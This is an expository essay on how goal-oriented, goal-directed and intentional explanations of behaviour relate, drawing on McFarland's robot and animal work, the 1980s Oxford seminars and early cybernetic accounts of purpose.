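# Goal-Oriented and Intentional Explanations of Behaviour

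## The question and the terms it needs

Behaviour is goal-oriented if it tends towards some end state, whatever causes the behaviour. A teleological explanation accounts for a thing by the end it serves or tends towards. An intentional explanation is narrower because it cites what an agent believes, wants or intends. Biologists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1940s about how the two relate. Some hold that a system can have goals without having beliefs, desires or intentions. Others hold that talk of goals always depends on an intention, either in the behaving system or in whoever made it. A few, including the ethologist David McFarland, have doubted that a science of behaviour needs goals or intentions at all.

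A thermostat keeps a room at about 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A salmon swims back from the sea to the stream where it hatched. A rat presses a lever and food arrives. A person runs for a train. In each case, an onlooker can name the end state and will usually be right about what happens next. But this doesn't explain why the behaviour is directed at that end state, and the explanation differs from case to case.

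In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett points out that a thermostat's switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. That rule explains what the device does without any reference to 68 degrees, let alone a desire for 68. Bennett concludes that when one physical account explains the same behaviour as the one intentional account, the intentional account is false, however stimulating. Gary Cziko's *The Things We Do* describes a more complex thermostat. Someone turns a dial, the setting becomes a signal, and a comparator (a part that checks one signal against another) adjusts the output until the signal for the actual temperature matches. In this thermostat a physical signal does carry the goal, but a human operator sets it.

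Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts how the biologist Ernst Mayr explained homing in salmon. Mayr held that an evolved program, chiefly genetic but open to learning, encodes the endpoint before the fish sets off, so the future arrival does not have to cause the earlier swimming. Okasha thinks the program is at best a metaphor, since genes react to their surroundings and do not work as a fixed store of instructions.

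The rat's pressing has two possible explanations. Past meals may have created a habit of pressing, in which case food explains the behaviour only through the rat's history. Or the rat may press because it represents the food and the fact that pressing brings it. Almost everyone would explain the person's behaviour by an intention. She means to catch the 8.10, which is why she is running and why she would hail a taxi if she twisted her ankle.

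### McFarland's grades

McFarland worked on animals and machines together. In *The point of view of a zoologist*, he argues that anything that comes in successive versions, living or not, tends towards the best design for the selective pressures or market forces acting on it. A 2008 Times Higher Education review of his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* suggests that he kept the distinction between animals and machines mainly as a courtesy to the reader.

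In the book he sorts systems by the role a goal plays in them. The blog post *Guilty Robots* quotes the definitions from another review. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour, for instance by stopping, once it reaches a certain state. A goal-seeking system has a design that makes it work towards a goal "without the goal being represented within the system". A goal-directed system contains a representation of the goal that informs its behaviour.

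McFarland's book starts from a robot night watchman that has to budget its energy, and adds abilities to it. A similar robot can illustrate the grades, though the upgrades described here are not McFarland's. When the simplest version runs low on battery, it wanders the warehouse at random until its contacts happen to touch the charging plate, and then its motors cut out. It is goal-achieving because it stops when it reaches the plate, even though nothing guides it there.

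Now the engineer hangs a lamp over the charging plate and fits two light sensors, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side. More light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the robot curves left, towards the lamp. If someone pushes it off course, it curves back. This version is goal-seeking, but no part of it represents the charging plate. If a cleaner moves the lamp, the robot drives to the lamp's new location.

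For the goal-directed version, the engineer removes the lamp and stores the plate's coordinates in memory. A routine compares them with the robot's estimate of its own position and steers to reduce the difference. If the engineer overwrites the coordinates, the robot drives somewhere else. It still drives to where the plate used to be if someone takes the plate away. Okasha describes some, but not all, goal-directed animal behaviour as working this way, with an inner state that represents the goal, a comparison and a correction.

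These definitions have the awkward result that two thermostats could belong to different grades even if they kept identical rooms at identical temperatures. Bennett's switch is goal-seeking. Cziko's version has a signal for the desired temperature, so it looks goal-directed if a signal counts as a representation.

Intentional behaviour is the remaining grade, and it is much harder to say what upgrade would make the watchman capable of it. In the ordinary sense of "intentional", which is not a definition of McFarland's, the robot would have to be set on recharging and drive to the plate because of that. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) moves straight from goals represented in the mind to intentional action, and contrasts both with mere functions, which the agent does not represent. McFarland does not make that move so easily. In an extract from his book on the blog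 of its publisher, OUP, he remarks that computer scientists have no problem giving a robot explicit representations, but have not managed to give it the other aspects of mentality. More memory would therefore not make the watchman's behaviour intentional.

The same extract contains a thought experiment about a robot sheepdog. Its overriding rule is to keep the flock together, and the handler can only urge it to go faster or slower. One day a sheep is lame, and the handler, who wants to leave it behind, orders more speed. The robot speeds up a little, then slows again, as its rule requires. The handler repeats the order. At first nothing happens, but then the robot suddenly speeds up, abandons the lame sheep and rounds up the rest. The designer later explains that this was a "type-II" model, the same as the ordinary one but a bit more intelligent.

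McFarland says only that it is tempting to think the machine realised what the handler wanted. He feels the same temptation about his dog Border, who comes and yips at him when she wants to go out. An observer can ask a robot's designer, though this designer's answer is not much help, and a child can talk. Neither source is available for a dog. The grade of a system is therefore a fact about its internal workings that an observer may be unable to infer from its behaviour.

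### Intention, intentional states and representation

Philosophers use "intentional" more broadly than the everyday "on purpose". An intentional state is any state that is about something. The runner's belief that the train leaves at 8.10 is about the train, and so are her wish that it left later and her fear of missing it. None of these is an intention. An intention is the particular intentional state of being set on doing or bringing about something. A person can badly want to catch a train without intending to run for it. Evidence that a rat has belief-like states about levers would therefore not settle whether the rat intends anything. Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, notes that philosophers argue on conceptual grounds over whether animals, computers or even humans have intentional states of any kind. He would rather use their theories as starting points for empirical work.

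*On representation, goals and cognition* (1995), by Peter Lanz and McFarland, separates representation from information. Information exists whether or not anything uses it. The rings of a tree, for example, carry information about its age. A representation presupposes design and requires a user, meaning a system that accesses the information. By 2008 McFarland also required an *explicit* representation to have a physically identifiable bearer and a user that is something or, as he put it, "most likely someone".

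In the goal-directed watchman, the stored coordinates are the bearer and the steering routine is the user. An engineer could truthfully say that the wiring of the lamp-following version embodies the assumption that power is where the light is, but that information is implicit in how the machine is built, and no component carries it for another to use.

The words "most likely someone" leave it unclear, though, whether the user has to be someone. If a steering routine can be a user, any warehouse robot may have explicit goals. If the user has to be someone, goal-directed behaviour already presupposes an agent and hardly differs from intentional behaviour. McFarland's remark about computer scientists fits the first reading better.

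In everyday talk, people mostly ignore all this. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes, quoted in Noble (2022), *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, held that common sense does not require us to settle whether an intention is explicit and real or merely tacit. When we say that someone intends to catch a train, we are not usually claiming that some physical item in her head corresponds to that specific intention.

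### Levels and reduction

A level of description is how finely or coarsely someone describes a system. The same runner can be described as a mass of nerve impulses, a set of control rules for balance and pace, or a woman catching a train. The level chosen can determine whether the description shows a goal. Noble tells a story about the zoologist J. Z. Young, who discovered the squid's giant nerve fibre. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley won a Nobel Prize for the mathematical model of the nerve impulse they developed using that fibre, and Young is said to have commented that this was a bit like giving the prize to the typewriter and not to the author. The fibre's purpose is to let the squid jet away from predators quickly, but even good equations for the impulse are at too low a level to show that.

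Reduction is the stronger claim that facts of one kind are nothing over and above facts of another kind. An exchange from the 1960s shows how easily the weaker idea can hold without reduction. The philosopher Charles Taylor had defended teleological explanation in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). Noble, a physiologist, objected that the defence seemed to need differences in behaviour with no matching difference in the nervous system, which he found hard to believe. Taylor replied that it needed no such thing. If the behavioural states are B1, B2, B3 and the neural states that accompany them are E1, E2, E3, every B can have its E, and the E series may still look like a jumble while the B series shows a pattern that explains what the agent does.

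Noble answered that the validity of teleological explanation then becomes a conceptual rather than an empirical issue, and he still thinks so. Taylor's reply shows that even if everything has a neural correlate, it doesn't follow that the neural account is the explanation. But it does not show that the B facts are anything over and above the E facts, so a reductionist could accept the whole picture.

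### Three senses of "a higher level"

Reductions usually run from a higher level to a lower one, such as from minds to nerves or from cells to molecules. The proposal that teleology reduces to intention at a higher level runs the other way, and "higher" can mean several things here. The following division, which is neither McFarland's nor Okasha's, separates these meanings so that evidence for one claim isn't mistaken for evidence for another.

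On the *whole-system reading*, the system as a whole has intentions, although its parts do not. This fits the runner easily, since she intends to catch a train and none of her neurons does. Applied to the salmon, it is a bold claim about the minds of fish. Hardly anyone would defend it for the thermostat.

On the *maker reading*, the goal belongs to someone above the system, who built it or set it. "Above" here means something like higher in a chain of command, and has nothing to do with how finely the system is described. Cziko's thermostat fits this reading well, since whoever turned the dial chose the 68 degrees. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander describes a machine that fires a laser at whatever appears blue. He insists that it minimises nothing and only does what its program specifies, and he leaves it to the machine's handlers whether to see a goal there. *On representation,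 goals and cognition* allows for such cases by accepting that goals look different to the agent, the designer and the naive observer.

The maker reading has trouble explaining the salmon, which had no maker. McFarland was willing to treat natural selection as a designer, but a mindless one, and a mindless designer has no intentions that could give the salmon a goal. Anyone who holds the maker reading as a general theory must therefore deny that the salmon has a goal, or say that its goal is only figurative.

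On the *pattern reading*, an intention is a pattern visible only in a coarse enough description. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On the whole-system reading, something about the runner makes her an intender, apart from the success of such predictions. The pattern reading has no such requirement, so its defenders must explain why the thermostat does not qualify, if indeed it does not. Bennett's rule about competing physical accounts is one way to exclude it. Projectivism is a related view on which observers read goals into nature rather than find them there. It differs from the pattern reading because a pattern can be in the behaviour whether or not anybody looks for it.

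### Two uses of "goal-directed"

The vocabulary can also cause confusion. Okasha shows that "goal-directed" has one meaning in the mid-century debate over feedback and another in the study of animal minds. Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel applied it to processes that reliably reach an endpoint despite disturbances, such as development from embryo to adult, the regulation of body temperature and migration. Researchers on animal minds reserve it for behaviour that stems from belief-like and desire-like representations. An insect flying towards a light is goal-directed in the first sense, but it is a stock example of what doesn't count in the second, in contrast to a rat finding its way out of a maze. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the insect is goal-directed while agreeing on every fact about it. Mayr had a separate term, "purposive", for behaviour that involves a mental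 representation of the goal.

McFarland's usage differs from both. He requires an internal representation of the goal, which excludes the lamp-following robot that the feedback theorists would probably include. He does not require beliefs and desires, so a pair of stored coordinates may be enough. "Goal-oriented" is the better word for the wide sense, which leaves "goal-directed" for behaviour guided by such a representation.

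### The Oxford seminars

Much of this vocabulary came together in seminars on how to explain animal and human behaviour, which the philosopher Alan Montefiore and Denis Noble ran at Balliol College, Oxford, during the 1980s. Wilkes and McFarland were co-organisers. Noble traces his interest to the exchange with Taylor. He recalls that the debate mostly set Montefiore and himself against Wilkes and McFarland, so each side had a philosopher and a scientist. McFarland, if Noble understood him correctly, took intentions to be feelings that people experience but that need not influence their behaviour.

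The seminars led to a book, *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (Montefiore and Noble, 1989), which added two contributors. Shawn Lockery outlined how physiologists might study intentional behaviour, and Dennett wrote for the volume without having attended the seminars. McFarland questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of either goal-directedness or intention. At the other extreme, Montefiore argued that nobody can make sense of meaningful language without such concepts, and that an understanding of human behaviour must therefore include them. Noble denied that intentions cause neural events but held that intentionality is responsible for our actions.

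The participants did not divide neatly into sides. Noble and Wilkes agreed that an intention could not cause behaviour the way a nerve impulse causes a muscle to move. Wilkes was not a strict behaviourist, and she doubted that intentional and non-intentional explanations are often true rivals, because they usually address different puzzles. She wrote that several years of discussion had left her "more confused at the end" than she was "at the beginning". McFarland seems to have kept his doubts, and Montefiore and Noble gave him the last chapter, "A Challenge Renewed".

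## McFarland's case against goals in explaining animals and robots

McFarland accepted that animals and robots end up in useful places, such as at a water hole or on a charging plate, but he doubted that an internal representation of the place explains how they got there. His reason came more from economics than from philosophy. An animal has several needs and only one body, so it has to divide its time among them. McFarland thought that an animal that divided its time well would have no use for a represented goal.

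### The trade-off argument

McFarland starts from the principle of optimal design, which holds that successive versions tend towards the best design for their circumstances. He infers that all successful robots must have certain design features in common. The main ones concern the availability of the resources that keep the robot going and how easily the robot can get at them. He means real robots, "as opposed to laboratory toys", presumably because only a real robot has to do enough useful work to justify its upkeep.

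Natural selection favours some animals over others, much as buyers favour some robots. A guard robot that never let its battery drop below 90 per cent would hardly ever run flat, but it would spend much of the night charging and nobody would buy it. One that never left its post would guard well until its battery died. Buyers want a robot that balances charging and guarding, just as an animal has to balance feeding against drinking, keeping warm, courting and watching for predators. McFarland titled a 1992 paper "Animals as Cost-Based Robots", and the Times Higher Education reviewer described his approach as a blend of behaviourism and economics.

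The right balance shifts constantly because the value of a mouthful of food depends on how hungry and thirsty the animal is, how far away the water is, and whether there is a hawk overhead. McFarland then argues that an animal or robot can strike this balance at each moment by weighing what it needs now against what it can get now, without representing any end state.

The last step in McFarland's argument is that holding to a goal would harm an animal. A bird that represents a full stomach as its goal and sticks to it would keep pecking as a hawk came down. A bird that weighs feeding against fleeing at every peck would leave earlier and live to have more chicks, so selection should favour it. McFarland contrasts these two ways of behaving in the title of his 1995 chapter, *Opportunity versus goals in robots, animals and people*.

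The claim that goals are harmful needs much more support than the claim that they are unnecessary, and McFarland's own standard for intelligence doesn't provide any. According to the synopsis on the bookseller Blackwell's site, McFarland and Thomas Bösser's *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots* (1993) defines intelligent behaviour by its outcome, whatever the mechanism. They thought we could learn as much about intelligence from a bee's accurate navigation on a cloudy day and a moth's simple hearing as from human models. If outcome is the standard, a robot with a stored goal is exactly as intelligent as one without when the two behave equally well. Anyone who thinks goals are harmful has to show that the robot with a stored goal behaves worse.

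### A rule with no goal in it

McFarland had been working on the details since the 1970s. He described an animal's condition by a list of quantities such as hunger, thirst and body temperature. If each quantity gets its own axis, the animal's condition at any moment is a point in a space, and a boundary in that space separates the conditions the animal can survive from those that kill it. *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) calls this boundary the lethal hull.

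Comparing a shortage of food with a shortage of water requires a common measure of how bad each is. In 1976 Richard Sibly and McFarland took the cost of a shortage to be the square of the deficit. Squaring makes large deficits disproportionately urgent. Reducing a deficit from 6 to 5 lowers the cost by 11 (36 minus 25), while reducing one from 2 to 1 lowers it by only 3. Wawerla remarks that they chose the square purely for mathematical reasons.

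A simple decision rule follows if the cost of a deficit *d* is *d*². Let *r* be the availability of the resource and *k* its accessibility, which limits how fast the animal can consume it. (In Wawerla's example, a bowl of soup is more accessible with a spoon than with chopsticks.) If the deficit shrinks at a rate of *r* × *k*, the cost falls at a rate of 2 × *d* × *r* × *k*. The 2 is the same for every resource, so the total cost falls fastest if the animal goes for the resource with the largest *d* × *r* × *k*.

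McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, merged availability and accessibility into one number, the cue, which a robot could calculate from its current sensor readings. This reduces the rule to multiplying each deficit by the matching cue and acting on the larger product.

Suppose a robot has a food deficit of 6 and a water deficit of 4. The food is some way off, so its cue is only 0.5, while the water is close and has a cue of 0.9. Multiplying each deficit by its cue gives 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 for food and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 for water, so the robot drinks, even though its food deficit is larger. If the cues stay the same, it keeps drinking until its water deficit drops below about 3.3. The water product is then less than 3.0, and the robot turns to the food. If someone had covered the water at the start and cut its cue to 0.2, the water product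 would have been 0.8 and the robot would have gone to the food at once.

Someone who watched this robot pass a pile of food to reach the water would say that its goal was to drink. The robot multiplies each of its two deficits by the matching cue and compares the results. Nothing in this calculation represents being at the water or having drunk.

If the robot calculates the deficit by subtracting its current water level from a stored number for a full tank, though, a critic could call that number a represented goal, much like the signal for 68 degrees in Cziko's thermostat. McFarland could reply in two ways. First, the deficit could come straight from a sensor, such as a spring under the tank that rises as the tank gets lighter, so that no part of the robot stands for a full tank. Second, even a stored number for a full tank isn't the goal that the observer named, which was to get to the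 water and drink.

The book *Understanding Intelligence* treats the observer's mistake as part of a general "frame-of-reference problem". A robot's designer is often also its observer, and can easily slip from describing what the robot does to making claims about what is inside it. But behaviour arises from the robot's interaction with its surroundings, so a description of the behaviour needn't match any internal part. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* makes the same point as a joke. The robot consults a series of advisers, one of whom explains that it contains several agents, one wanting less blue in the world and another wanting less yellow, and that they might agree to take turns. Explaining the two-resource robot as a hungry agent bargaining with a thirsty one would be just as easy and unhelpful.

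### What the robots and simulations did

McFarland and Spier tried the rule on real robots. Luc Steels, working with McFarland in Brussels, had designed a walled arena where robots had to keep themselves charged. As Wawerla describes it, a blue light marked each charging station, and boxes with lamps on top drew on the same fixed supply of energy. A robot could "work" by bumping into a box, which reduced the box's consumption for a while and left more energy for the robots.

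Steels's original controller for these robots resembled a represented goal even less than the cue-and-deficit rule did. Several small rules ran at the same time, each adding to or subtracting from the wheel speeds. One slowed the wheels when energy was available from the charger, so the robot stopped on the charging station and drove away once its battery was charged or the competing boxes had lowered the supply. To an onlooker, the robot would have seemed to come for a charge and leave once it had got one.

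The cue-and-deficit rule caused a problem on the real robots. When a robot could not sense a charging station, its energy cue was zero, so the product of cue and deficit was also zero and the robot would never look for a charger, however flat its battery was. Spier solved this with an "ambient cue", a small value that the cue never falls below. With an ambient cue of 0.1, for example, an energy deficit of 8 gives a product of 0.8, and the robot searches for a charger if its work product is lower than that. Wawerla describes the ambient cue as the robot's trust that the resource exists somewhere. The constant does embody an assumption about things the robot can't currently sense, though "trust" is a generous description of it.

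In simulation the rule did well. In 1996 Spier and McFarland gave an artificial agent tools that changed how accessible each resource was. The agent that used the full product of deficit, availability and accessibility did better than one that never used tools and one that always did. In 1997 they compared the cue-and-deficit rule with four rivals while varying how far the agent could sense and how the resources were distributed:

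| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Nearest | Consumes whichever resource is closest |
| Largest deficit | Goes for whatever it lacks most, and searches if none is in view |
| Lowest cost | Estimates its deficits after each possible trip and meal, and picks the option with the lowest total cost |
| Lowest cost with fallback | Does the same, but takes the closest resource if the chosen one is out of view |

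Spier concluded that the cue-and-deficit rule did very well in every environment, and that only the last strategy beat it, in a single environment with twenty scattered resources and short-range senses. Wawerla looked at the same graphs and agrees that the second and third strategies did poorly. But he thinks the fourth did about as well as the cue-and-deficit rule, and that going to the nearest resource did remarkably well for such a crude strategy.

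The second strategy's poor performance is the best evidence here for McFarland's claim about harm. An agent that searches for what it lacks most, and passes up everything else on the way, is the closest in the comparison to one that sticks to a goal regardless. But the results can't show that goals in general are a handicap, because the comparison included no agents that remembered where they had last found food or planned a route, and those might have gained most from a represented goal.

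Spier and McFarland later added learning to the model. They put a simulated agent in a Skinner box, the apparatus in which a laboratory animal works a lever or similar device for a reward, with two devices that each delivered a different resource. Spier argued that the model could explain why an animal stops working for a food that has become unpleasant to it. That would be important if true, because researchers often take such a change as a sign that the animal represents the food. Wawerla points out, however, that the value for that food was set to zero directly, without simulating the poisoning. He also does not think Spier showed that the agent learned how available each resource was, although it clearly learned how accessible each one was.

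Benedict St Johnston, a roboticist at Edinburgh who reviewed McFarland and Bösser's book, doubted that their approach could handle emergent functionality. Engineers use this term for a useful result of several simple processes, none of which is designed to produce it. Recharging in the Brussels arena is an example. St Johnston asked how a robot could assess the consequences of such behaviour.

One answer is that the engineer can assess the consequences beforehand so that the robot doesn't have to, and natural selection can do the equivalent for an animal. But this answer is a problem for McFarland, because the two-resource robot doesn't represent the squared cost either. "It minimises its total cost" is an outsider's description, just like "its goal is to drink". Wawerla has a related complaint about the cycles of working, finding fuel and refuelling that McFarland and Spier used to describe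 their robots. He calls them a description and rationalisation of behaviour, and says it isn't clear how they help to generate any.

McFarland therefore can't reject goals just because the robot doesn't represent them, since it doesn't represent costs either and he keeps those. He needs to argue that costs predict the behaviour better, as they do in the worked example. When someone covers the water, anyone who knows the robot's deficits and cues will expect it to give up and go to the food, whereas someone who thinks its goal is water will expect it to keep trying.

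### When switching is expensive

Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, object that the rule is purely reactive and so fails to cope with the cost of switching between activities. It also has no look-ahead or planning.

Suppose, in the made-up example, that the trip from the water to the food adds 1 to both deficits. The robot starts with a water deficit of 4, drinks until the deficit is about 3.3, and leaves. It arrives at the food with a water deficit of about 4.3, thirstier than when it began drinking. Drinking a little more would have put off the trip back. Distance does give the robot some persistence. If cues get stronger as it approaches, then once it reaches the food it will eat for a good while before the rule sends it back to the water. But this persistence is a by-product of the sensors and has no particular relation to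 how much the trip adds to the deficits.

Wawerla and Vaughan instead model a robot with one work site and one refuelling site. Travelling between them takes time and energy, and work is worth less the later the robot does it. They show that it makes sense for the robot to stop working only when it has just enough energy left to reach the charger, or else never to stop, because stopping earlier would delay valuable work without any benefit. In their simulated office, the trip took about 85 seconds and drew about 2 amps, using less than 2 per cent of the battery.

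The other option is never to stop to recharge, so the robot works until it dies. Suppose the first stint of work earns 100, and spending the return-trip energy on work as well would earn another 10. The robot can then earn 110 and die, or recharge and keep working. If each stint is worth half as much as the one before, recharging every time is worth 100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200 in total, so the robot should recharge. If each is worth only a twentieth of the one before, the total is about 105, so it should work until it dies. Wawerla and Vaughan suggest rescue missions as a case where this might be right. McFarland might have liked the result, since it makes even the robot's survival one consideration among others. But a robot can't work out whether to recharge from its present deficits and cues alone.

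Experimental evidence also counts against constant re-weighing. *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes tests in a simulated world that Tyrrell had used to compare ways of choosing actions. An agent with a hierarchy of behaviours outperformed agents in which all the options competed in parallel, even though the world changed quickly and set many conflicting goals, which ought to favour keeping every option open. The paper argues that for complex intelligences, full reactivity may not be worth the complexity it adds to the choice of action.

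Commitment can be beneficial, then, but it doesn't require a represented goal. An engineer could add a bonus of 1.0 to the product for whatever the two-resource robot is already doing. The robot would then drink until its water deficit fell to about 2.2 instead of 3.3, but it would still contain no representation of having drunk. The losses from switching between activities are a good reason to reject the idea that the best design weighs everything afresh at each moment, but they don't undermine McFarland's more modest claim that good behaviour is possible without represented goals.

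### Goals as one term in the trade-off

Switching aside, the claim that goals do harm has a weakness, because hardly anyone who believes in goals thinks that having one means pursuing it regardless of everything else. The bird that died did that when it kept pecking despite the hawk. The woman running for the 8.10 represents catching the train, and that representation guides where she runs. But if a child falls over in front of her, she will probably stop, because other considerations can outweigh her goal.

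A robot can have the same arrangement. The two-resource robot could store the coordinates of the last place where it found water and, when no water is in sight, estimate the water cue from its distance to that place. The products would still determine whether it goes for water or food. When it goes for water, it would steer by the stored coordinates, as the goal-directed watchman did. The robot would then be goal-directed by McFarland's own definition while still trading off its needs at every moment.

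A robot that remembers where the water is can drive straight there, while one with only an ambient cue has to search. The memory is worth having if the benefit of less searching outweighs the resources needed to store and update it, and if the water doesn't move too often. So the principle of optimal design, which McFarland used against represented goals, will sometimes favour them.

Some researchers assume that goals and trade-offs are compatible. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, start from goal-directed systems and examine the trade-offs these systems have to make among performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility. McFarland could fairly reply that they assumed the goals rather than found them. But if goals and trade-offs are compatible, evidence that an animal makes trade-offs is not evidence that it lacks goals.

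### The Teleological Imperative

McFarland went further in 1989 in "The Teleological Imperative", a chapter in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals*. Okasha summarises his position at the time as the radical view that not even human behaviour is genuinely goal-directed. On this view, natural selection has programmed people with the delusion that their own and other people's actions have goals.

Part of this is quite plausible. Okasha cites studies suggesting that people have a built-in tendency, from a young age, to see intention and purpose where there is none, and he allows that the tendency may have evolved because it helped people survive. It could help because someone who treats every rustle in the grass as something that is after him will run when there is a leopard, even if he fairly often runs when it is only the wind.

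An evolutionary origin doesn't make a belief false. Natural selection presumably also gave people their tendency to believe that cliffs are dangerous. McFarland therefore needed a separate reason to call the belief in goals a delusion. Okasha's best guess is that McFarland did not believe in mental representation, because he saw no way to reconcile everyday talk of beliefs and desires with neuroscience. Okasha compares this with the eliminative materialism of the philosopher Paul Churchland, who held that everyday psychology is a false theory and that scientists will eventually discard beliefs and desires rather than find them in the brain.

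This doesn't quite match what Noble remembers from the Oxford seminars. Noble describes intentions as feelings that exist but may not cause anything, while on Okasha's account there are no representations that could make up an intention. Both could be right, since a person might feel determined to catch a train but be wrong to think that a represented goal is moving her legs.

Denying all representation leads to a well-known difficulty. A delusion is a false belief, and a belief is a representation, so if there are no representations, nobody has ever been deluded about goals, and McFarland did not believe his own theory. Churchland answered this kind of objection by comparing it to a defense of the old idea that living things contain a vital spirit. The defender argues that anyone who denies the idea must have no vital spirit and must therefore be dead, but this assumes the theory in dispute.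 In the same way, an eliminativist can say that he is describing his position in everyday terms only until better ones are available.

That answer shows that eliminativism doesn't plainly contradict itself, but it helps McFarland less than it helps Churchland because McFarland's claim was more specific. He explained why people have the delusion, and explaining a false belief assumes that the belief exists. He would have to explain instead why people tend to say certain things and react in certain ways. He would then have to say what makes those statements false without mentioning what they represent, which nobody has an easy way to do.

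McFarland may not have needed to go so far. Okasha points out that cognitive science now routinely credits organisms and their subsystems with non-conscious representations, and that philosophers have made considerable progress in saying what these representations are and how they explain things. If that work is sound, the gap McFarland saw between neuroscience and representation is narrower than he thought. Wilkes, who was often on his side in the seminars, had a more cautious aim. Noble quotes her as examining only whether a scientific theory might do without one mental term, intentions. Such a theory could still contain representations of food, distance and danger.

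### From denial to doubt

Wilkes thought it was impossible to dissolve one question from the seminars, that of what counts as "realism" in psychology. McFarland took it up in *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), where he contrasted realism about beliefs with functionalism. A realist, in his sense, credits an animal or robot with a belief only if the belief can in principle be identified apart from its role in the system. A functionalist also credits it with beliefs that are merely implicit in its design and operation. Most philosophers instead define functionalism as the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, and someone can hold that view while thinking that mental states are real.

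Under McFarland's version, a functionalist can say that the two-resource robot believes there is water nearby and wants to drink. A realist will look for the parts that correspond to that belief and desire. He may find a voltage that carries the water cue and a circuit that uses it, so he might grant that the robot explicitly represents the cue's strength. But he won't find an explicit representation of drinking as a goal.

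With these definitions, McFarland no longer had to deny that anyone represents anything. People have plenty of explicit knowledge, since they can put it into words. His 1995 paper with Lanz had already distinguished representation from mere information, which suggests that he accepted the existence of representations by then. He called a process "cognitive" only if it manipulates explicit representations, so even an animal finding its way home may not count unless it uses something like a map.

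McFarland mostly declined to say which animals meet the standard. Dennett, whose own view is an example of what McFarland calls functionalism, reads him as repeatedly concluding in the book that there is not yet enough evidence, even for his own dog, Border. For instance, McFarland grants that an animal that seems to teach its young behaves *as if* it wants the pupil to do something. He finds the functionalist reading enough to account for the behaviour, but he doesn't infer that the teacher has no explicit wants.

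By 2008 McFarland had retreated a long way from his 1989 position, which, on Okasha's account, treated even human goals as a delusion. He now accepted that humans have explicit beliefs and left the status of dogs open. This later position is much easier to defend and fits the trade-off argument better. If a simple rule could produce a behaviour, that is a good reason not to infer a represented goal from the behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that there is no goal.

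The Times Higher Education reviewer read the book differently, as trying to show that only an "alienist" prejudice stops people from accepting that robots could have full minds, and that this prejudice will fade as people come to think of robots as "us" and not "them". The reviewer notes that this point comes only in the book's final sentences. It seems hard to reconcile with realism as McFarland defined it, because whether a robot has an explicit belief should depend on what is inside the robot, not on how people feel about it.

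## Goals explained by how a system is organised

McFarland asked whether anything inside an animal or robot represents its goal. An older approach does not depend on the answer. Under this approach, a system has a goal if its parts work together to reach some end state and to correct departures from the path towards it. Goals are then real, and both people and torpedoes can have them.

### Negative feedback

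The approach grew out of war work. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one.

Wiener and Bigelow then joined the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to write a general account of purpose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admit that this definition is vague, but their examples clarify it. A roulette wheel and a clock have no purpose of this kind. The clockmaker had a purpose,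 but the clock's hands are not moving towards any final position. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have such a purpose, because heading for the target is part of how it works.

A target-seeking torpedo steers by negative feedback, which means that the size and direction of its current error control what it does next. For example, a torpedo pointing 20 degrees to the right of a ship might correct its course by removing half of the error it detects every second.

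1. The steering detects an error of 20 degrees and turns the torpedo 10 degrees to the left, which leaves an error of 10.
2. A second later it detects 10 degrees and turns the torpedo 5 degrees to the left, which leaves 5.
3. A current pushes the nose 7 degrees to the right, so the error is now 12.
4. The steering turns the torpedo 6 degrees to the left, then 3, then 1.5, and the error shrinks again.

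The feedback is negative because each turn opposes the error. The present error causes the present turn, so, as with Mayr's program for the salmon, the explanation doesn't make a future event the cause of an earlier one.

Feedback can also increase an error. If the steering turned the torpedo by two and a half times the error, 20 degrees to the right would become 30 to the left, then 45 to the right, and the torpedo would miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-chasing machine that overshoots like this, and compare it with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers guess from the resemblance that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

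They thought that some purposeful acts involve no correction along the way. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes and nerves to adjust the movement once it has begun. The snake needs a signal from the frog before it strikes, but if the frog then jumps, the snake misses. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour that the error controls throughout, so the strike is purposeful but not teleological.

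### The blood and the marble

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose work Okasha summarises, developed this into what he called the system-property view. He gave two marks of goal-oriented behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines them without words like "goal". A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course for the outcome.

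Nagel's example is how the body keeps the water content of human blood at about 90 per cent. This process is plastic because the level recovers both after someone drinks a litre of water and after she sweats through a long run. It is persistent because, if she starts running again before her blood has recovered, her kidneys hold back even more water.

But a marble in a bowl seems to have both marks too. It ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it starts, and it rolls back if someone flicks it away. Nagel didn't think the marble had a goal, so he added a third condition, orthogonality. Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure, but it is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law. Roughly, it requires that the disturbance and the response to it can vary independently of each other.

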